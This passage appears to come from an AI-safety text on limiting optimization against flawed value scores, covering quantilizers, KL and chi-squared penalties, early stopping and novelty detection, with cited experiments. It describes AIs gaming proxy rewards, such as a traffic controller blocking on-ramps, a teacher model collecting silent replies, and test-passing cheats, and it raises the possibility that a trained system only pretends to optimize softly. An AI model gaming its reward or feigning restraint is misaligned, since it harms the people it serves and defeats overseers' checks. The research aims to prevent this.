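Concept divergence can make a quantilizer favor actions that A overrates. Suppose A overrates a fraction f of the base actions so much that they outscore all the others. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q will then pick one of them with probability f/q. If f is 0.001 and q is 0.01, that probability is 10%. It reaches 100% once q is as low as f.

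The value of f is tiny for the wired body, because hardly any nurse would think of the operation. It could be much larger for ordinary mistakes. Perhaps one nurse in a thousand would give the patient a sedative that leaves her calm, smiling and agreeable. If A rates that week above a real recovery, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose the sedative one time in ten. So quantilization protects people well against states that no one would bring about by ordinary means, but poorly against A's errors about things people already do.

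### Soft optimization and the choice of q

The bound can help in choosing q. Suppose A is evenly spread from 0 to 10 across the base actions and overstates H by 0.05 on average, counting understatements as zero. The top fraction q has an average A of 10 − 5q, of which at most 0.05/q is overstatement.

| q | Average A | Largest possible average overstatement | Guaranteed average H |
|---|---|---|---|
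| 1 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 9.50 | 0.50 | 9.00 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5.00 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 50 | None |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.1. Lowering q to 0.01 raises the average score a little but makes the guarantee no better than for plain imitation. If A's average overstatement were 100 times smaller, the best q would be 0.01, with a guaranteed H of 9.9. A more accurate model of value therefore allows a harder search before the guarantee starts to weaken.

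Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) generalizes this idea, which researchers call soft optimization or mild optimization. He proposes that an AI learn a range of plausible value functions, measure how reliable that range is on normal actions, and use the result to decide how hard to optimize. The best rule is sometimes a plain quantilizer and sometimes one that also avoids the top-ranked actions, whose scores are least certain.

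Gillen expects this to make alignment easier because the AI would need only a goal for one task, such as running an experiment, and some examples of people doing the task well and badly. It would avoid strange outcomes even if no one had described them. He admits that the method would strongly limit what the AI can do until methods for learning values improve, and that developers would be tempted to bypass it.

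Later that year he and several co-authors asked why an agent should ever optimize softly. An agent with correct beliefs about the errors in its own score wouldn't need to, because it could discount suspiciously high scores and then maximize the corrected score. In practice, the actions that score highest tend to lie where the designers have the least data, so the result depends on the agent's prior assumptions. If those are wrong, Goodhart's law applies again to the corrected score. The case for soft optimization thus depends on people being unable to tell the AI exactly how unreliable its values are, which seems a safe assumption. But the team had worked mostly with toy examples and had not yet tested soft optimizers against ordinary ones.

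A similar proposal is to make AIs risk-averse. In a discussion published by the research organization Forethought, one of its proponents describes AIs for which each further gain matters less than the one before. Such an AI prefers a sure modest result to a gamble on a huge one, so it is less likely to risk a rebellion. Risk aversion doesn't help with concept divergence, though, because the wired body still has the highest score and the AI can get it for certain. The proponent also says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Gillen raises the worse possibility that a system trained to optimize softly might only pretend to do so.

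### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

How well a quantilizer works depends on its base distribution, and nobody can write down the probability of every action a good nurse might take. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human writing and prompting it to answer as a good person who wants to do the task. Drawing 1/q answers and keeping the best gives roughly a quantilizer. The post notes that the model might write as someone who only believes they are good. Among thousands of answers, one might even come from an imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist.

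The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model only to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replied that this misses the point, since quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they start from. The commenter is right about what Taylor promised. The commenter thought the important weakness was a training distribution that is unsafe to begin with.

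Testing can give some assurance about the base distribution. To be 95% confident that catastrophes occur less than once in 100,000 actions, developers would need to see about 300,000 actions without one. They would also have to recognize a catastrophe, and they might mistake the smiling patient on sedatives for a good outcome.

Quantilization gives no protection if its base distribution was not chosen for safety. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses, but assumes a base distribution in which all options are equally likely. If most of those options are harmful, limiting expected harm to 100 times their average harm is useless.

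Even human actions can be a poor base if their consequences are extreme. Suppose that, through long chains of events, half of all ordinary actions turn out 1,000 points better than A indicates and the other half 1,000 points worse. People who act without knowing which are which break even on average. A quantilizer whose scores happen to favor the harmful half takes the losses without the gains that would offset them. The bound still holds, but it permits almost anything because the base distribution's expected harm is 500 points. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If only the harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, never from anything in between.

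### The loss of performance and the pressure to lower q

A quantilizer will rarely do what the base distribution almost never does, unless q is very small. Suppose one in ten million of the plans researchers write would cure a disease. A quantilizer needs a q of about one in ten million to find such a plan reliably. If one in 100,000 plans from the base distribution would cause a catastrophe, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe at that q is 100, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

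Developers will want to lower q, but how much they gain depends on the task. If scores have a normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67, and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% therefore gains 0.7 standard deviations and allows ten times the harm, so a cautious company might decide against it. In tasks like drug discovery, where one plan in a million is worth more than all the rest together, the temptation to lower q is much greater.

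Finding an answer in the top 1% by sampling takes about 100 draws, and finding one in the top 0.01% takes about 10,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that this can compete with training a larger model for longer. A commenter who defended quantilizers replied that developers could train a second model on the selected answers, and that this model would produce answers of the same quality in one draw.

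Another commenter suggested asking only for the work of a fairly good biologist, then training the model on the answers so that the standard for "fairly good" slowly rises. This avoids a sudden jump to something unlike any person. But each round starts from the distribution the previous round selected, so the factors of 1/q multiply. After three rounds at q = 0.1, the expected harm could be up to 1,000 times that of the original distribution.

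### Sequences of actions

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose an AI chooses a number between 0 and 1 twice, and higher numbers score better. With q = 1/8, it picks both numbers from the top eighth of the range, which the base distribution does only once in 64 tries. If all the harm comes from such pairs, the quantilizer does 64 times as much harm as the base distribution, not 8 times. With ten decisions at q = 0.01, the factor could reach 100^10.

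When the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision, the factor stays at 1/q, but some harms come only from a combination of decisions. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share each minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as software. Coin tosses would almost never produce a dangerous program, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 can make each choice certain, so it could produce any program of that length.

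Treating a whole plan as a single action restores the factor of 1/q. This protects against dangerous combinations of actions, but ordinary risk still accumulates. If each decision has a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe under the base distribution, a plan of 1,000 decisions has about a 1% chance, and at q = 0.01 the bound is again 100%. The AI also has to sample whole plans in advance, so it can't simply react to what happens. Gillen suggests building the plan piece by piece, sampling each piece based on the earlier ones so that the result matches quantilizing the whole plan.

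### Satisficers that build maximizers

Quantilization is a stricter version of satisficing, the rule of accepting any action that scores above some threshold. If the threshold in the five-week example is 8, both the wedding and the wired body qualify, and satisficing gives no reason to prefer the wedding. A quantilizer chooses between them according to how likely people are to do each.

A satisficer can also meet its threshold effectively by building a maximizer to do the work. Armstrong raised this worry in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. MIRI answers that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer if people rarely do so when given a task.

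That answer was stronger in 2015 than it is now. People routinely hand tasks to AI systems, and a programmer with a hard problem may well set up a training run that optimizes a score. Such actions could make up a sizeable fraction of a present-day base distribution, and they would probably rank near the top. To remove them, developers would have to recognize every form of delegation.

### Experiments

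Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In each game, the score given to the AI differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, for example, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line, but the score measured only how far right the car was. The quantilizers learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction of the human games.

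The ordinary reinforcement learners all exploited the score. A car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, a hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, the quantilizers did better than these learners on what the designer wanted. In the hopping game, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, while those with larger q barely did. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

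The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so it was a poor guide to which game would go well. The small amount of pinball data may be part of the reason. With 380 recorded games, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 had about four to learn from, compared with about 38 in the hopping game.

Language-model developers already use best-of-n selection, which is close to a quantilizer. It samples n answers and picks the one a reward model scores highest. The chosen answer can't do more harm than all n combined, so its expected harm is at most n times that of a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If one answer in 1,000 misleads the reward model enough to outscore all the rest, best-of-100 picks such an answer 9.5% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

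Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how large n should be. Beyond a point they call the hacking threshold, true quality falls while the score still rises. They also analyse two gentler forms of selection. One picks randomly among the n answers, favoring higher scores, and the other randomizes the number of answers drawn.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a proof that the true quality of the highest-scoring of n answers, as n grows, either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which seems too general. Suppose answers have a quality of 1 if they score between the top 10% and the top 1%, or in the top 0.01%, and a quality of 0 otherwise. The highest-scoring of 30 answers then has an average quality of 0.70, the highest-scoring of 1,000 has 0.10, and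 the highest-scoring of 100,000 has nearly 1. Quality changes direction twice here, so finding one peak doesn't show how quality would change at larger n.

HedgeTune, their algorithm for finding the threshold, needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. This works for common flaws in a reward model, which show up in a modest sample. But a million labeled weeks from the five-week example would almost certainly not include the wired body, so the algorithm would find no threshold and recommend the largest n available.

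## Keeping an AI close to familiar states

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become than it was under a base distribution. Developers of language models more often limit the average change. During reinforcement learning, they penalize the model for moving away from a base distribution, which is usually the same model before this training. They hope this keeps its answers close to those on which people checked the score.

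They measure the movement by KL divergence. For a trained distribution P and a base distribution B, it is

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / B(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x and the result is in units called nats. The ratio P(x) / B(x) says how much likelier the trained model is than the base to write x, and KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over what the trained model writes. A model that always gives an answer the base gives one time in 100 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Training then maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, and a larger β holds the model closer to its base.

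### What a KL limit permits

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each action it can choose 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so its KL divergence from the base is about 4.6 nats. An AI that behaves exactly like the base 90% of the time, and otherwise causes an event whose base probability is 10^-20, has a smaller divergence of about 4.3 nats. The event contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 10^-20), or about 4.4 nats, and the lower probability of everything else subtracts about 0.1. Yet this AI causes the event one time in ten, while the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10^18 tries.

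KL divergence is permissive because it depends on the logarithm of an event's improbability. If the AI causes an event 10% of the time, making the event's base probability ten times smaller adds only 0.23 nats to the divergence.

In the five-week example, an AI that always picks the wedding has a KL divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. With the same KL budget, an AI could instead pick the wired body 8% of the time and otherwise leave the person's life as it was. Its average A would be 9.3, compared with 8.7 for the wedding, but true happiness would fall to 5.3, below the 5.75 of an ordinary week.

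A penalty has the same weakness as a fixed budget. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the distribution that maximizes a penalized score. This is the same distribution produced by pushing a generator toward high scores with strength 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. The wired body becomes more likely than the wedding once β falls below about 2.1.

### Rare but enormous errors

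In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL limit can keep optimization useful. As in the earlier work on Goodhart's law, the answer depends on whether the error in the score has a heavy tail.

If it does, some AI can get an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by making a huge score slightly more common. The table shows this for the invented error from earlier, which exceeds a large value v with probability 1/v³.

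| Scores the AI favors | Base probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10^-6 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| Above 1,000 | 10^-9 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 10^-18 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

These scores come almost entirely from the error, so true value hardly changes. A developer who watched only the score and the KL divergence would see the score rise a lot while the divergence stayed close to zero.

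If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that light tails alone are not enough. In their counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies only where true value is middling. The highest scores therefore come from middling states, and average true value returns to the base's average.

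Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models. Scores for ordinary generated text were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. A search for high-scoring strings found one that beat the base model's average by about 1.9 points, but the base model's probability of writing it was about e^-1340. Using it just 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02 points. A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages text the base model would almost never write, such as gibberish, but it discourages readable bad answers much less, because the base model is far more likely to write them. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues also note that Gao and his co-authors saw quality fall under optimization, and they suspect that the reward errors in that study depended on quality.

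### When the base only predicts a trusted person

The base distribution is a network's imitation of people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitation is very different from staying close to the person. Suppose a nurse would never wire a patient's brain, but a model of the nurse gives the operation a probability of one in a billion because it can't be sure the nurse wouldn't do it. The model is an excellent imitation, but an AI that copies it exactly has an infinite KL divergence from the nurse, because it gives some probability to an act the nurse would never perform.

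Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the trusted person acts, and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis that fits the record so far can be altered by adding the rule "once event E happens, do whatever scores highest". If E has never happened, the altered hypothesis fits the record just as well and loses weight only for its extra length. If the rule takes 30 bits to write, following it adds at most 30 bits, or 21 nats, to the AI's total divergence from the imitator, however long the AI acts. This limit doesn't depend on how well the trusted person behaved. More data helps only by including the simplest events that had never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite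 enormous datasets.

They looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral, which supplied the base distribution. In a written conversation, a trained AI played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and another network scored how positive each student reply sounded. The AI had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it used much of the budget early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. An empty reply scored a neutral 0.5 and took up almost no space, so the AI could collect many of them. With 10 nats, it only partly established this pattern.

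A KL budget of 10 nats lets a trained model always do something that the base model does in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model as a teacher to the model trained with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time.

Silence did not become rarer in longer conversations with the same total budget. Developers usually average the penalty over tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time, and this can make the movement look smaller than it is. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 2,000 tokens.

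The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that, with only a small change, an AI can turn an imitation toward a simple behavior that people rarely or never display. It doesn't show that the highest-scoring behaviors tend to be simple, which the theorem also requires. The theorem assumes an ideal imitator, and no real network is one. A quantilizer that draws on an imitation has the same problem, but it can make the unwanted behavior at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the imitation.

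Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base, which keeps several plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions X, Y and Z probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, a second gives 50%, 50% and 0%, and a third gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The base then gives X 50%, Y 30% and Z 0%, and the remaining 20% is the probability that the AI asks a person for help. As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, an AI that stays close to this base stays at least as close to the real person. The requests for help also become rarer over time. But nobody yet knows a practical way to build such a base, and the proposal has not been tested in experiments.

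### Limiting which states an AI visits

A small change in each action can lead to very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a simulated AI that doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its score also rewards saving money, so it gives slightly less insulin each time than the base policy. Its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patients' blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

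They therefore limit the AI's occupancy measure, which is how often it is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the ratio P(x) / B(x) instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. For the quantilizer with q = 0.01, the χ² divergence is 100 − 1 = 99. An AI held to the same limit could cause the event with a base probability of 10^-20 only about once in a billion tries. That is still far more often than the quantilizer could, but much less often than the one in ten possible under the KL limit.

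Let r be the correlation between A and H over the states the base visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in H ≥ (1/r) · (gain in A − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where both gains are relative to the base and in standard deviations. The result holds even if A and H have nothing to do with each other in states that the base hardly ever visits. Suppose r is 0.9 and the scores are normally distributed. Choosing from the top 10% then guarantees an improvement of at least 0.5 standard deviations in H. Choosing from the top 1% guarantees nothing, because the χ² term grows faster than the gain in A.

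In the five-week example, the correlation between A and H is 0.997, so the penalty for always picking the wedding is about 0.14 standard deviations, while the gain in A is 1.2. Always picking the wired body gains 18 standard deviations but incurs a penalty of about 2,500, so the AI picks the wedding.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties in simulations. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

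| Task | Base | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

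Without a penalty, the AI did worse than the base at every task. In the traffic simulation, which scored it on average speed, it blocked the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could go faster. The usual KL penalty prevented most of the damage but hardly improved on the base in the pandemic task, and not at all in insulin dosing. Limiting states is equivalent to limiting actions for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for agents that take many steps.

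These results use the best strength of each penalty, chosen by true reward, which developers of a real system can't see. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this criticism in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and train against the worst reward that still has correlation r with the score. Their AIs did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also found that AIs trained with the earlier method still visited states that the base never visits, because the second network that estimates how unusual a state is had too little training. Longer training reduced the problem. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network flagged no such states, and Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether there were none or the network had missed them.

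The χ² penalty handled the wired body well because the calculation used the body's true base probability of one in a billion. A network trained on a few million examples could hardly estimate a probability that small.

### Stopping early

Developers can also stop optimizing before the harm starts. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues trained AIs in many small artificial worlds on scores that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward first rose and then fell as optimization strength increased.

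The explanation is geometric. The possible ways of behaving in such a world form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Moving in the direction of the score also raises true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and this new direction may lower true reward.

The stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the score and the true reward. The AI stops when the gain in score per unit of change in behavior falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, it stops when the rate falls to half the steepest. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every run, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world.

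The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than θ, which can happen when concepts diverge. The angle between A and H is about 5 degrees over the four ordinary weeks, but about 128 degrees when the wired body is included. A developer who estimated θ from familiar states would set it far too low, and the AI would stop too late.

### Widening the range step by step

Developers can let an AI move slightly beyond the familiar range, have people judge the new states, correct A, and repeat. This works best with a cap on how much likelier any outcome can become at each step. By the same reasoning as for testing a base distribution, if an event never appears among n judged outcomes, its probability is probably below 3/n. If the next step makes every outcome at most k times as likely, the event's probability is probably below 3k/n. With 10,000 judgments and k = 10, that is 0.3%.

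Under this scheme, the probability of the wired body would start at one in a billion and reach at most one in 10,000 after five steps and one in 1,000 after six. People would probably see the first cases around then and could correct A before the AI chose the operation routinely. Limiting each step to 1 nat of KL divergence would be much less safe, because a single step could raise the probability from one in a billion to 6%.

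*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose the cap from data. The method records how often a trusted system breaks a stated constraint, such as a ban on false medical claims. It reweights these records to estimate how often a more strongly optimized system would break it, then picks a cap that keeps the rate within a limit the user has set. The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data, but it assumes that the world stays the same and that somebody can tell when the constraint is broken.

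Such a procedure needs people's judgments, not only more scores of the same kind. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies language models trained on an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. Suppose two kinds of answer pass the check, but one kind is correct and the other is a cheat. The training record is the same whichever kind is the cheat, so any correction that suppresses the cheats in one case would suppress the correct answers in the other. A KL penalty uses only the model and the check, so it can't guarantee to tell the two kinds apart. The quantilizer's bound still holds because it doesn't depend on telling them apart.

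Moya and colleagues show that audits remove the obstacle. An audit reveals whether a particular accepted answer is correct, and training can then push against the errors. In their experiments, auditing some of the answers reduced cheating and increased correctness. The guarantee covers only the model's current behavior and requires a correction strong enough to outweigh the incentive to raise the score. It also assumes that the auditors' verdicts are true, which is doubtful for a patient who only looks happy.

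Judging real outcomes also means that some people live through the bad ones. If an AI instead described its plans for approval first, people would again be judging appearances, as with the siren worlds.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar state

An AI that noticed when a state was unfamiliar could stop and ask. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes penalizing an answer by how far its internal features lie from those of familiar answers, relative to how much familiar answers usually vary in each direction. By the same measure, three degrees above average would be very unusual for body temperature but not for room temperature, which varies more.

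Such a detector can detect only differences that its features represent. For example, a detector that read a network's late stages would have classified the noise-like images in the metamer experiments as familiar.

A detector can also be too sensitive. Every day is unprecedented in some respect (Filan's example is that the Bitcoin blockchain is longer than ever before), so an AI that asked about every novelty would be useless. It is better to ask only when plausible hypotheses disagree, as the cautious imitator does, but this fails if all the hypotheses share the same mistake.

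### When the benefits lie in unfamiliar states

People want some things that no familiar state contains, such as a cure for a currently incurable disease. If the base would propose the right treatment only once in ten million tries, a quantilizer is unlikely to find it unless q is tiny. A KL budget of 4.6 nats allows a 32% chance of proposing it, for the same reason that it allows a 10% chance of the 10^-20 event. The limit applies equally to cures and disasters, so whether loosening it helps depends on A.

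*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same dilemma in reinforcement learning. Unless the reference behavior is already good, staying close to it limits what the AI can achieve, but loosening the penalty for departing from it lets the AI exploit mistakes in the score. The paper proposes repairing the score with feedback. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also argues that a KL penalty limits learning. It proposes steering training toward regions where small changes to the model barely change the score, because the score is expected to be more accurate there.

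Some developers have already dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that recent large-scale training of reasoning models succeeds without it, and calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" that doesn't repair a flawed score. That is fair, but a hedge is useful when nobody knows where the flaws are. Some of those reasoning models were also trained with rule-based rewards, which are easier to trust than a learned score for happiness.

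Limiting risk does not always reduce performance. In experiments on designing biological molecules, Prinster and colleagues found that a moderate limit on risk could improve the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work.

It also matters which part of a plan is unfamiliar. A new drug is an unfamiliar molecule, but if it works, it returns patients to ordinary health, which people know how to judge. Developers could let an AI search widely among molecules while keeping patients' lives close to familiar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried something similar, limiting the states an AI visits but not its actions. Compared with limiting both states and actions, this did better in their pandemic simulation and worse in their insulin dosing simulation. Developers would have to list what must stay familiar, and a side effect on anything missing from the list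 would go unnoticed.

An AI kept close to familiar states can't deliver the benefits of a new kind of life. If people could live for 500 years, judgments about ordinary lives wouldn't settle whether the last 400 were good. People could extend lives by a decade at a time and ask those who lived them, but the answers would come slowly, and an AI that waited for them would lose much of its speed advantage.
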